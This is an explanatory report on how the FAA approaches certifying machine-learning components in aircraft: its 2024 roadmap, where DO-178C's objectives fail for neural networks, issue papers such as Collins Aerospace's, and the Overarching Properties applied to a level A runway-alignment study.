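# The FAA's position on assuring AI in aircraft, and whether DO-178C is enough

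## How aircraft software is approved and what the FAA's roadmap says about AI

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States and must approve a new airliner's design, including its software, before the aircraft can carry passengers. Since 2011 the main standard for developing that software has been DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, from RTCA, a non-profit organization that publishes aviation standards. Its methods suit programs that engineers design and write line by line. Manufacturers now also want to use programs in aircraft that learn their behavior from data, a process called machine learning. The result is often a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights.

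The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, Version I of July 2024, sets out the agency's plan for approving such programs. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for models that stay fixed once training ends, but judges its existing software guidance inadequate for them. These positions are consistent because regulations and guidance serve different purposes.

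### Regulations, means of compliance and standards

Regulations are law, and the relevant ones describe a result. For small airplanes, the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) requires that essential equipment perform its intended function throughout the airplane's operating and environmental limits, and that other equipment not adversely affect the airplane or its occupants. Another section, *Equipment, systems, and installations*, ties the tolerable frequency of a failure to its severity. Catastrophic failure conditions must be extremely improbable, hazardous ones extremely remote, and major ones remote. Airliners have a similar general rule, § 25.1309, which applies to nearly any system on the airplane. *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended the airliner regulations to standardize how manufacturers assess system safety. These requirements concern what a system does once it is on the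 airplane, so they apply to neural networks as well as to hand-written software.

A means of compliance is a method that the FAA accepts for showing that a design meets a regulation. The agency often publishes these methods in advisory circulars, which are not binding. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its circular on § 25.1309, the FAA says that the method it describes is voluntary and that it will consider others that applicants propose.

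Industry committees write the standards, and regulators take part in those committees. DO-178C gets its official role from another circular, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which the FAA lists as active. In it, the FAA recognizes DO-178C and ED-12C, the equivalent document from the European standards body EUROCAE, as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance for software. An applicant that chooses DO-178C must follow the circular in all applicable respects and should satisfy every objective that the standard sets for the software's level of criticality.

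A developer whose neural network cannot satisfy some of DO-178C's objectives is not breaking the law, but it cannot drop those objectives and still claim compliance through DO-178C. It has to persuade the FAA that other evidence shows the network meets the regulation.

### Assurance levels and the structure of DO-178C

The number of objectives depends on how serious the effects of a failure could be. Manufacturers determine this in a safety assessment, for which the FAA points to two guidelines from the engineering standards body SAE International, ARP4754A and ARP4761. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out what would happen if each one failed or misbehaved, and classify the worst effect. They use that classification to set a design assurance level (DAL), from A to E, for the software or hardware that performs the function.

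A fly-by-wire airliner, for example, uses electrical signals to carry the pilot's commands. The software that moves its control surfaces belongs at level A because an error could crash the airplane. Software that regulates cabin temperature could be level D if the worst a fault could do is make passengers uncomfortable.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 71 |
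| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 69 |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin or significant extra work for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin, slight extra work or some discomfort | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

Regulators use the levels because nobody knows how to calculate a failure rate for software. On an airliner, "extremely improbable" means roughly one occurrence or fewer in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate rates of that kind for parts that wear out or break at random. Software does not wear out, but a design error is present from the first flight and causes a failure whenever the triggering inputs occur. Regulators therefore accept a disciplined development process, with more rigor required where a failure would be more dangerous, instead of a failure rate.

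DO-178C sets out objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and the evidence a developer should produce. The FAA lists its processes as planning, development, verification, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the certification authority. The applicant first writes a plan for the authority. Engineers then turn the system requirements into high-level software requirements, refine these into an architecture and low-level requirements, and write the code. Reviews and tests check each stage against the one before it. Documented links, known as traceability, connect every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that verify it.

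The biggest jump in the table is from 26 objectives at level D to 62 at level C. At level D, the developer mainly has to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements, and the FAA does not include the source code in the data that define the approved design. From level C upward, the developer must also check the low-level requirements and the code, and measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code's structure the requirements-based tests have exercised. Level A adds two objectives to those of level B, the most demanding form of structural coverage measurement and a check on machine code that has no counterpart in the source. More of the objectives at the higher levels also require independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking.

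RTCA has written supplements to DO-178C for particular techniques. The FAA's circular recognizes those on model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to verify software). It lists none on machine learning.

### Origin and scope of the roadmap

In 2022 the Research, Engineering and Development Advisory Committee, an outside body that advises the FAA, recommended that the agency publish an AI roadmap. Its Subcommittee on Aircraft Safety repeated the request a year later. *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA*, by the agency's chief scientific and technical adviser on AI, Trung Pham (2023), reproduces the text of that request. The subcommittee said companies hesitated to put machine learning into new products because they could not tell how to get it certified. It dismissed other regulators' roadmaps as "vague, ambiguous, and not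 useful", and asked for the order in which the FAA would issue guidance on systems of different criticality, on training and test data, and on updates to models in already approved aircraft.

The FAA began planning its AI roadmap in January 2023 and discussed it with industry twice before finishing the draft in June 2024, according to Pham (2024), *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*. David Boulter, the agency's associate administrator for aviation safety, signed the document on July 23. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported that the FAA quietly released it at a meeting of specialists the next day and found "no real surprises" in it.

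Compared with what the subcommittee requested, the roadmap is mostly a statement of approach. The FAA puts the work in order, from low criticality to high, and settles the question of updates in principle, but it offers no criteria for judging training data. It also notes that the actions it lists do not dictate the specifics of certification.

The roadmap mainly covers the safety of AI in aircraft and related systems for in-flight operations, which Pham shortens to "onboard software". While consulting industry, the FAA added the use of AI to improve safety, for example by searching flight data for patterns that precede accidents. It left out the use of AI to make airspace more efficient, and also the ethics of AI and its effects on society, over which the FAA has no authority. A separate strategy covers the agency's own wider use of AI.

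The FAA planned to update the roadmap periodically, but as of December 2026 no second version appears to have come out. In June 2026 the United States described the FAA's approach to AI to a regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. Its paper, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026), deals mainly with tools for analyzing safety data and mentions no revised roadmap. The FAA presented Version I as part of a national framework under Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The aircraft regulations do not derive from that order, so revoking it leaves the core of the plan in place.

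### The seven principles

The FAA's first principle is to work within the aviation ecosystem. Developers and regulators should use existing civil aviation requirements, processes and methods, "except where they are found to be inadequate". For instance, a difficulty between pilots and an AI system counts as an ordinary human-factors problem unless the AI introduces a risk that other automation would not. The FAA argues that aviation became safe through clear responsibility, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and attention to aircraft in service, and that AI should fit into that practice. The exception leaves open whether existing methods are adequate for AI, and the FAA itself invokes it for software guidance.

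Under its incremental approach, the FAA will not yet write a single guideline on the evidence required for all AI, arguing that the technology is too varied and experience with it too limited for one to work. Instead, companies and the agency are to learn from individual projects, using issue papers, which record how the FAA will settle a novel question for one project. They also share what they learn at open technical meetings. At one in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE presented their planned standard for machine learning, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Negotiating each project separately leaves room for new ideas, but the FAA admits that uncertainty about acceptable methods keeps products off the market, which was the advisers' original complaint.

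The FAA uses the safety continuum to decide where to introduce AI first. The continuum is the range of risk that society accepts, from scheduled passenger flights, where it accepts the least, to experimental aircraft and drones. A function's place on that range can change its DAL. For example, the FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate for a system on a small uncrewed aircraft even if its failure could cause loss of control, which could be catastrophic on an airliner. The agency would start with functions whose failure has minor effects and move up as experience grows.

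It is uncertain how far experience with level D software will apply to more critical levels. At level D, developers don't have to meet most of the DO-178C objectives that concern a program's internals, which is where neural networks differ most from conventional code. Many successful level D projects could therefore show that networks perform well in service without establishing what evidence would satisfy an inspector at level A. The FAA says research is still needed on scaling methods from low-criticality advisory systems to safety-critical ones.

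The roadmap has three other principles. The first is to focus on safety, because the FAA's authority is limited to it. Bias in training data can still fall within that authority. For example, the designer of a system that monitors pilots' health must show that it works for pilots of every ethnicity. The second is to use industry consensus standards as means of compliance where they are suitable. The third is to avoid personifying AI, which in the FAA's terms can perform the functions of an autopilot but cannot be a copilot. The agency is concerned about responsibility, which passes from the pilot to the designer as automation takes over a task, and which an algorithm cannot hold. Pilots also need to know how a system malfunctions, and a system that does a person's job may fail in ways a person would not.

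### Learned AI and learning AI

The remaining principle separates two kinds of AI by whether the designer still controls the algorithm in service. Learned AI does not change in operation. The developer trains it and assures its safety before installing it, and the aircraft's normal in-service monitoring then covers it. The developer may collect flight data and train an improved version, but each new version must go through safety assurance before release, which limits how often the system can be updated. Learning AI keeps changing in service. The FAA avoids the more common terms "off-line" and "on-line" learning because readers might think they refer to an internet connection.

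The FAA describes learned AI as fixed and deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. But it also refers to "the stochastic nature of AI", which is not quite consistent with that description. Training involves chance, for example when the developer starts from random weights, but the finished model can still be deterministic.

The FAA's two central judgments concern learned AI. Its performance-based regulations "are expected to be adequate for the safety of learned AI implementations". But its existing guidance for software and complex hardware (such as custom chips) "is not adequate to address learned AI implementations", chiefly because designers cannot trace learned weights back to requirements. In slides for its advisory committee, the FAA (2024) had also said that AI's unique attributes "inhibit the use of traditional software assurance processes".

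The FAA's judgment on regulations is an expectation that approvals of real systems will have to confirm. An aircraft that already has a standard airworthiness certificate must go through certification again before AI can be added, and the applicant must then show that the system performs its function and that the design keeps the effects of failures acceptable. The judgment on guidance leaves DO-178C in place. The FAA intends to apply conventional software standards "to the greatest extent possible" and keeps the existing method of assigning DALs as a starting point. It regards turning a finished model into software as "entirely traditional" work, and its difficulty is with the model that training produces.

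Learning AI is harder to assure because there is no finished version to approve. A system might learn something false or peculiar in service and perform worse than it did when it was approved. The developer would have to assure the learning process or build checks into the aircraft's operation. An FAA web page, *Technical Discipline*, states that the safety of systems that keep improving during their operating life "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The FAA leaves open whether its existing regulations will suffice for these systems and raises the possibility of new ones, for instance to require active monitoring or recurrent certification.

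For that reason, the agency gives learning AI a lower priority and treats it as a research topic. In 2024 it thought that internationally harmonized methods for highly critical learned AI might be possible within three to five years, with focused research. It expected work on learning AI to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years.

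## Where DO-178C fits a neural network and where it does not

The gap in the FAA's software guidance is easiest to see by following one network through it. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev and Holzapfel of the Technical University of Munich and Schumann, who works for a contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center, trained a network to find airport signs in pictures from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. The aircraft system around the network is hypothetical, but they compared its development with DO-178C's objectives one by one.

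### From requirements to code

The first steps are the same as for any other program. At system level, the sign reader must recognize signs less than 75 meters away with a precision of at least 95%, numbers the engineers chose arbitrarily. They used such requirements to write high-level requirements for the network, such as finding signs between 10 and 30 pixels tall and processing each image within 100 milliseconds. Reviewers can check all these requirements for errors and contradictions, and testers can check the finished program against them.

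For a sign reader coded by hand, the next step would be to write low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. One requirement might define which shades count as red, and another might describe how to find the edges of a rectangle. Nobody writes such rules for a neural network, because a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels on the training images. In the FAA's view, the learned algorithm takes the place of the low-level requirements.

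The FAA calls the stage after training, when programmers implement the finished network in code, "entirely traditional". The network is by then a long list of multiplications, additions and other simple operations with fixed numbers. Programmers can trace their code to the network's definition and run the same inputs through both to check that the results agree. DO-178C's processes for planning, configuration management and quality assurance also apply, although large sets of images need extra tools to track versions.

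Even the conventional part needs some care. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers, with software that may not suit an aircraft, and then transfer it to a smaller onboard computer. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the transfer can introduce subtle differences unless developers control it rigorously.

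### Traceability, training data and failure analysis

Tracing requirements down to code shows that the developer has implemented every requirement. Tracing code back up to requirements shows that every piece of code has a purpose, which helps expose unintended functions. In a neural network, no single weight is responsible for recognizing red signs or ignoring billboards, because each answer depends on many weights, which can also affect many other answers. The FAA therefore describes the links between requirements and design as "broken". Engineers can trace the code up to the network's definition but no further.

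DO-178C lets developers keep certain data, such as configuration tables, in files that are verified separately from the code. A neural network's weights seem to qualify, but the developer must then verify all the program behavior that results from the file's contents. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) consider that practical for a small table and impossible for a large network.

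Much of what engineers would normally write down as requirements is implicit in the training data. For the sign reader, the training images and the written requirements together serve as the high-level requirements, because the images determine what the network learns to do. Reviewers can check whether the images are accurate and suitable, but they cannot work out from them why a particular weight has its value.

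In a follow-up study, *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues wrote requirements for the data themselves. The images had to include three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each of distance, camera height and sideways offset. The team tagged every image with its conditions and used a software tool to link the tags to the requirements. This restores a kind of traceability that people can inspect, but it links the requirements to the data rather than to the network's weights.

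The tags also show how hard it is to judge whether data are complete. The listed conditions can be combined in 1,296 ways. One of the two image sets came from the earlier study, whose final synthetic set had 500 images. To meet the requirements, the data must include each condition but not each combination. The requirements also list distances from 10 to 16 meters, although the system is supposed to work up to 75 meters. In *I'm Here to Learn*, Pham, the FAA's AI adviser, told the journalist Rick Adams that data must be complete, "but nobody knows how to assure that completeness requirement."

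Neural networks also make failure analysis harder. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways a component can go wrong and work out the consequences of each. They can read a conventional program to find out, for instance, what it does if a sensor stops sending data. The FAA warns that a network's abnormal behavior "may not be identified, or even identifiable". It suggests extensive stress testing of the component and further tests of the system and the aircraft, but those tests can find failures only under the conditions that someone thought to include. Engineers can also assume that the network might give any wrong answer and design the rest of the system to contain the error, but then the safety case depends on that containment.

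### Why structural coverage stops working

DO-178C uses structural coverage to find missing tests. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. If the tests leave some code unexercised, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may do something that no requirement calls for.

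Measuring code coverage works for hand-written programs because they tend to handle different situations in different branches of the code. A neural network runs much the same instructions for every input, and its weights determine how it handles each situation. Full code coverage is therefore weak evidence that the tests have covered the different situations.

For example, suppose a network should return the distance between two numbers, |x1−x2|. It can do this with relu, a function that returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. The correct formula is relu(x1−x2) + relu(x2−x1), but suppose training left the second term as relu(0.2·x2−x1).

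| Input (x1, x2) | First term | Second term | Network's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 10) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The programmer writes relu once, and the network calls it for both terms. In the test (3, 1), the first call receives 2 and takes the "positive" branch, and the second receives −2.8 and takes the other branch. This single test also executes every statement, and it satisfies the level A measure because the only decision contains a single condition. The test passes with 100% coverage, but for positive inputs the network is wrong whenever x2 is larger than x1.

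Suppose a programmer had written one branch for when x1 is larger and another for all other cases, with the same mistake in the second. The test (3, 1) would not have executed the second branch. The coverage report would have shown that, and a test such as (1, 3) would have exposed the error.

A careful tester would try (1, 3) on the network anyway, because the requirement shows that either number can be larger. The sign reader takes in 49,152 numbers for each picture (128 by 128 pixels in three colors), and its important cases are harder to list. One input can also cover all the code in real networks. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment with a testing tool called DeepXplore, in which a single randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage.

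Researchers have proposed measures for networks, such as whether the tests have activated each neuron (one of the network's small computing units). This measure would help in the example, because (3, 1) never makes the second term positive. A tester looking for an input that does might try (1, 10) and discover the fault. But in larger networks, behavior depends on combinations of neurons, and 1,000 neurons can have up to 2^1000 on-off combinations. Dmitriev and colleagues say the new measures need further analysis before anyone can assign them to assurance levels.

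### What FAA officials and researchers say

According to RTCA's *Webinar Taps FAA Chief Scientist for Perspective on Assuring Safety of AI/ML* (2024), Pham credited existing regulations and standards, including DO-178C, with supporting aviation's good safety record. Pham also listed traceability among the challenges of bringing AI into the approval process. The safety record is good evidence that DO-178C works for programs engineers can read, but much weaker evidence that the same checks would find errors in a neural network.

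In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, a talk at an ICAO workshop, Pham (2025) argued that a component's requirements come from the system it belongs to, whatever method the developer chooses, so its verification should not depend on that method either. Pham presented this as an engineering perspective, not as policy. It favors testing a network against its requirements like any other component. But DO-178C also requires checks on a program's internals, partly because nobody can test every input. If those checks no longer work for a network, testing has to provide more of the evidence. Pham acknowledged part of this problem to Adams, calling the lack of explainability "a major problem" because developers struggle to describe what a trained component does.

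The FAA's web page on AI does not settle whether DO-178C fits a fixed neural network, because its remark on traditional design assurance may apply only to systems that keep improving in service.

The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, which the agency's NextGen office prepared with NASA at the direction of Congress, is more specific. It mainly concerns air traffic management, but it also covers DO-178C and its equivalent for ground systems. The plan notes that both standards call for complete traceability and comprehensive tests of typical inputs, and that neither deals with training and test data. These criticisms apply to the sign reader. The plan also notes that many AI systems do not give repeatable results, but this is less of a problem for a fixed network, which can return the same output every time for the same input. The plan assumes that developers will lock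 the algorithm before use.

The industry's own standards bodies had reached a similar view by 2021. That April, SAE International and EUROCAE published a joint statement of concerns about AI in aeronautical systems (SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022). As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarize, the committee was concerned about whether training data are sufficient, how to limit unintended behavior, and how a component with statistical performance would interact with conventional systems. It concluded that traditional development assurance was not sufficient on its own, which leaves a role for DO-178C alongside additional methods.

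The newest of these documents, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA research report published in June 2026, also recommends adding AI-specific standards and certification processes. It examines run-time assurance, in which a separate mechanism monitors a system during operation and intervenes if the system behaves incorrectly. The recommendations are research findings, not FAA policy, and they do not reflect experience gained since the work ended in September 2024.

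### The case for compliance at levels D and C

Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a developer can already meet every applicable objective at level D. They treat training as part of system design, which comes before software development. Following DO-331, RTCA's supplement on model-based development, they treat the finished network as a design model that is then handed to software engineers. The network counts as the low-level requirements, and the written requirements it was developed from count as the high-level ones.

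The argument succeeds because level D omits the objectives that a neural network cannot meet. The developer does not have to verify low-level requirements, trace them to higher ones or measure structural coverage. Of the 26 objectives that level D does include, half concern planning, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the authority, which hardly depend on the technology. The other 13 concern development and verification. The paper excludes two of these, on separating software of different levels and on separate data files, because its design involves neither. Reviews of written requirements and tests of the finished program can satisfy the remaining 11.

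The sign reader shows what such evidence might look like. Dmitriev and colleagues created 500 images with a flight simulator and reserved 30% of them for testing. They added about 50 real frames, mostly from online videos, and sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements they tested. Average precision on the combined set exceeded 99%. The team wanted to demonstrate the method, and 50 real images can't establish much about performance at an airport. Even if the sign reader made no mistakes on 50 randomly chosen images, its true error rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

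Meeting the objectives does not guarantee that a regulator will accept the result. Schumann (2022), in *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, presented the workflow to the EUROCAE working group and claimed that it could meet all objectives at levels D and C, but also said that no recognized means of compliance existed for machine learning, even at low criticality. The FAA has since agreed, through an issue paper, on a method for one level D network, an advisory function from Collins Aerospace.

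Level C is harder to meet because it adds objectives on low-level requirements and structural coverage. The level C version of the sign reader can warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft is about to cross a holding line without permission. Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 objectives from DO-178C and DO-331. They report meeting 14 directly and covering four by testing the network itself instead of the final onboard code. They justified the other five by adding a second network and a monitor.

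Different people developed the two networks, using different designs and programming languages. One network learned from images made with the simulator FlightGear and the other from images made with X-Plane. The monitor blocks the output if the networks classify the sign differently or if the boxes they draw around it overlap too little. With this cross-check, the paper assigns each network to level D while keeping the whole system at level C.

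Four of the five objectives are the ones that the earlier sections would predict:

- identifying low-level requirements that do not come from higher ones, so that the safety assessment can consider them
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones
- covering the low-level requirements with tests
- executing every statement in the code, as a meaningful measure of testing

The fifth concerns data and control flow between parts of the program. According to the study's table, conventional analysis could satisfy it, though the team did not include that analysis.

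The second network replaces the missing evidence with an argument that two dissimilar networks are unlikely to make the same mistake. The weights are still not traceable, and coverage is no more informative. Since an applicant using DO-178C should satisfy every objective for its software level, the FAA would have to accept that substitution. The study offers limited support for it, because the team set the monitor's threshold to keep output available more than 95% of the time, not from a measured rate of shared mistakes. If both networks fail to detect a sign in fog, their outputs match and the monitor blocks nothing. If the monitor does block an output, the crew may miss a warning they needed.

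### Why the argument weakens at levels B and A

The most critical version of the sign reader would steer an aircraft with no pilot to correct it. The team places it at level B or A, depending on the aircraft, and leaves it for future work. This version is difficult partly because the higher levels require more of the evidence that networks cannot supply. In the example above, one test satisfied statement coverage as well as the seemingly stricter decision coverage required at level B and modified condition/decision coverage required at level A.

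The two-network design also loses much of its value above level C. ARP4754A allows a developer to lower the assurance level of two sufficiently independent components by one level each. In a level C system, both networks drop to level D, where the difficult objectives no longer apply. In a level B system, each network would still have to meet level C, and in a level A system, level B, so the objectives on traceability and coverage would apply again.

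Another option is to give a conventional monitor the full assurance level and the network a lower one. This works best when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as when a program rejects any steering command outside fixed limits. It is less clear how a conventional program could check whether a network has missed a sign. In its roadmap, the FAA similarly asks why a run-time assurance backup that can guarantee safe performance should not be the primary system.

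More testing cannot easily close the gap either. It would take about three billion failure-free hours to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a failure occurs less than once in a billion flight hours. For conventional software, regulators accept a disciplined process in place of such proof. In an FAA-sponsored report of July 2026, Paul, Prince and colleagues instead based their case for a level A runway alignment system on the Overarching Properties.

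## How the FAA fills the gap: issue papers and Overarching Properties

An applicant whose neural network cannot meet DO-178C's objectives has to agree on another method with the FAA. They currently do this through issue papers, one project at a time. The FAA is also funding research on the Overarching Properties, which would replace a fixed list of objectives with a structured argument that a system is safe.

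### How an issue paper works

Issue papers are much older than the FAA's work on AI. The lawyers Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* that, under a 2014 agency order, FAA staff write them for unusual designs whose acceptance could set a precedent, generally with input from the designer. For a new aircraft, one issue paper identifies the airworthiness standards that apply, and another covers compliance with them.

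The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for a fixed neural network, so the main question is what evidence would satisfy them. An issue paper can settle that without changing the law. A special condition, by contrast, is a binding requirement that the FAA writes for one design when the regulations do not adequately cover a novel feature. In its roadmap, the FAA expects "final special conditions" to record the criteria developed in individual projects, but it does not explain why a fixed network would need a special condition if the existing regulations are adequate.

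### Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude function

The Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace suggests the best altitude for a flight. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. The function is at level D, and Collins chose it as a low-risk trial. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, told an industry panel in October 2025 that "the goal was to test the certification path itself" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

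Collins began by sending the FAA a white paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, list its contents:

- the network's design and intended use, including the conditions in which it is supposed to operate
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, with its tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

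The FAA evaluated this material within its existing certification framework. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how such evidence could show compliance, and the FAA recorded the method in an approved issue paper, number SP06883WI-Q. According to Ford, Collins worked directly with the agency for more than a year. The method applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for specific types of equipment. Being only one part of a larger program did not reduce the assurance required of the network.

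The issue paper settles how Collins can show compliance. Collins must still produce the evidence for a particular piece of equipment, and the FAA must accept it. No public record appears to show whether the FAA has since approved equipment containing the function. Ford's remark that "we proved it could be done" refers to the certification path. Bezzecchi and colleagues report an agreed method but don't mention an approved product.

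The case also leaves the harder technical questions open, because level D omits the objectives that a neural network cannot meet. The function is also unusually easy to check, because engineers can compare the network's outputs with those of the algorithm it replaces. The developer of a network that reads airport signs has no such algorithm and must rely on people to label the pictures correctly. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the types of evidence but not the error rates that the FAA would accept, so another company could copy the white paper's outline without knowing what results would be good enough.

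The FAA has given some indication of what it wants to see from other applicants. In technical meetings with industry, it described six characteristics of a trained model:

- **Precision:** how closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the data.
- **Behavior:** what the model does both inside and outside its intended operating conditions.
- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of the model's error when it makes predictions in use.
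- **Level of confidence:** a quantitative assessment of how good the output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

The FAA expects applicants to turn these characteristics into requirements for each system and show that the finished system meets them. Most of the six characteristics concern the finished model, whereas many of DO-178C's objectives concern the software development process. Developers can measure precision and expected error on test data, but completeness is much harder to show for camera images than for a function with a few numerical inputs.

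### From single projects to general guidance

The FAA plans to turn the results of individual projects into general guidance. It has chosen three common uses of AI to study: solving equations faster, recognizing features in an image, and perceiving the surroundings. The Collins function fits the first, and the sign reader from the previous section fits the second. Once several issue papers on one use have reached similar answers, the FAA would write a certification position paper on it. Advisory circulars would follow when the policy is stable and other countries' authorities have agreed to it.

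| Planned document | Purpose | Date in the 2024 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | Ask applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss a certification path early | Draft in late 2024 |
| Policy memo | List considerations for the FAA and an applicant to discuss and record in an issue paper | Draft in late 2024 |
| Certification position papers | Set out stable policy for particular uses of AI | Early 2026 |
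| Advisory circulars | Give general guidance agreed with other authorities | None |

As of December 2026, the FAA does not appear to have published any of these documents. Its web page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*, last updated on September 28, listed no drafts. The first two dates were for drafts, so the agency could have met them by circulating the drafts internally. The position papers are more clearly late, unless the FAA has issued them without making them public.

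Even the memo would have told applicants what to prepare. Without it, a company has to learn the FAA's expectations from technical meetings, other companies' accounts and its own negotiations.

### Complaints about delay and the Senate bill

Companies complain that the issue-paper process is slow and hard to predict, and not only for AI. Inman and colleagues write that agreeing on standards for a novel aircraft takes a long time and involves large amounts of data and repeated exchanges between the designer and the FAA. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, executives from makers of new types of aircraft said that they could not tell which standards would apply and that the process lacked transparency. In *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (October 1, 2026), Matt Ryan reported that the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, had similar concerns about long approval times.

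A bipartisan group of senators introduced the *Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act* (S. 3885, 2026) in February. The bill would give the FAA 180 days to publish a plan for improving the issue-paper process. As far as practicable, the plan would have to include "stable policy" on subjects that issue papers and special conditions commonly address. The FAA would also have to publish expected time ranges for major steps, including its own responses. The business aviation association NBAA (2026) welcomed the bill because it would make certification more predictable.

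The Senate commerce committee passed an amended version on July 22, 2026, with three recorded votes against. The committee specified that the time ranges would not be binding and that the FAA could exclude complex issues from them. By early August, neither the full Senate nor the relevant House committee had acted.

The bill would probably do little for neural networks in the short term. It targets advanced air mobility, which includes electric air taxis, rather than AI. Its policy requirement also depends on how often a subject comes up, so a question that has arisen in only a few projects might not qualify.

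The FAA is waiting partly because AI systems and their uses vary so much. It also says that working on real projects keeps its criteria proportionate to actual applications, and that demanding too much of low-risk systems would prevent anyone from gaining experience. The moderator of Ford's panel, who had spent 20 years at the FAA, contrasted "building from concrete examples" with trying to regulate every possibility in advance.

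This is a good reason not to write detailed rules for level A now, but a weaker reason to withhold a list of topics for discussion, which the FAA planned to draft in 2024. The approach is also circular, because the FAA needs several similar projects before it can generalize, and uncertainty about its expectations discourages companies from starting them.

### The three Overarching Properties

The Overarching Properties come from work by the FAA and NASA on a way to approve any system, whatever technology it uses. The applicant has to show that the system has three properties. Each has a rough counterpart in DO-178C:

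| Property | What the applicant must show | Closest counterpart in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written description of the system's behavior correctly and completely captures what people want from it | Reviews of requirements |
| Correctness | The system behaves as described under foreseeable operating conditions | Reviews and tests against requirements |
| Innocuity | Anything in the system that the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect | Traceability and structural coverage, which help expose unintended functions |

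For each property, the applicant makes a claim and breaks it into premises, each of which needs its own evidence. The applicant chooses how to produce that evidence, and the FAA wants the rigor to match the risk. An applicant could therefore argue for innocuity without tracing individual weights to requirements. The FAA says the approach "shows promise" for technologies such as AI, but it is still a research topic and not an accepted means of compliance.

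A team led by the manufacturer GE has tested the idea in FAA-funded studies, which are not FAA policy. The first, *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), concerned a backup battery that powers an aircraft's flight recorder for several minutes if the main supply fails. Two neural networks estimated the battery's health and remaining charge so that maintenance crews could avoid unnecessary charging cycles. A failure would have only minor effects, and the team later acknowledged that this simple level D case had limited the scope of its arguments.

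*Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (Späth, Varchev, Staudacher and colleagues, 2025) also applies the Overarching Properties, to three machine-learning systems with different uses. The three arguments shared some common ground, but their strategies differed because the technologies and uses did. That supports the FAA's view that one list of evidence would not suit every system. It also means that adopting the Overarching Properties would not remove the need to negotiate each project.

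### A runway-alignment system at level A

For a harder test, the GE team designed a hypothetical system that steers an airplane along the center of the runway after touchdown. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) assigns it level A because a failure could be catastrophic, with or without a pilot to take over.

The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds a separate perception unit, where a neural network estimates the airplane's distance from the centerline and the angle of its nose. An input filter in each unit is supposed to block pictures unlike those used in training. The flight management system compares the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot. The team would use the Overarching Properties for the networks and their filters, and could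 use DO-178C and other existing standards for the conventional parts.

The study uses a public set of flight simulator images, with 179,327 for training and 26,396 for testing. All of them show the same runway from one model of airplane, a Cessna Caravan. The networks' creators cropped each image and reduced it to an 8-by-16 grid of gray values, so each network received only 128 numbers. They trained a separate network for each kind of lighting. The table gives each network's error on test images, measured as a loss that combines the squared errors in distance and angle, so lower values are better.

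| Test images | Network trained on all conditions | Network trained on that condition only |
|---|---|---|
| Overcast | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Morning | 3.2 | 2.3 |
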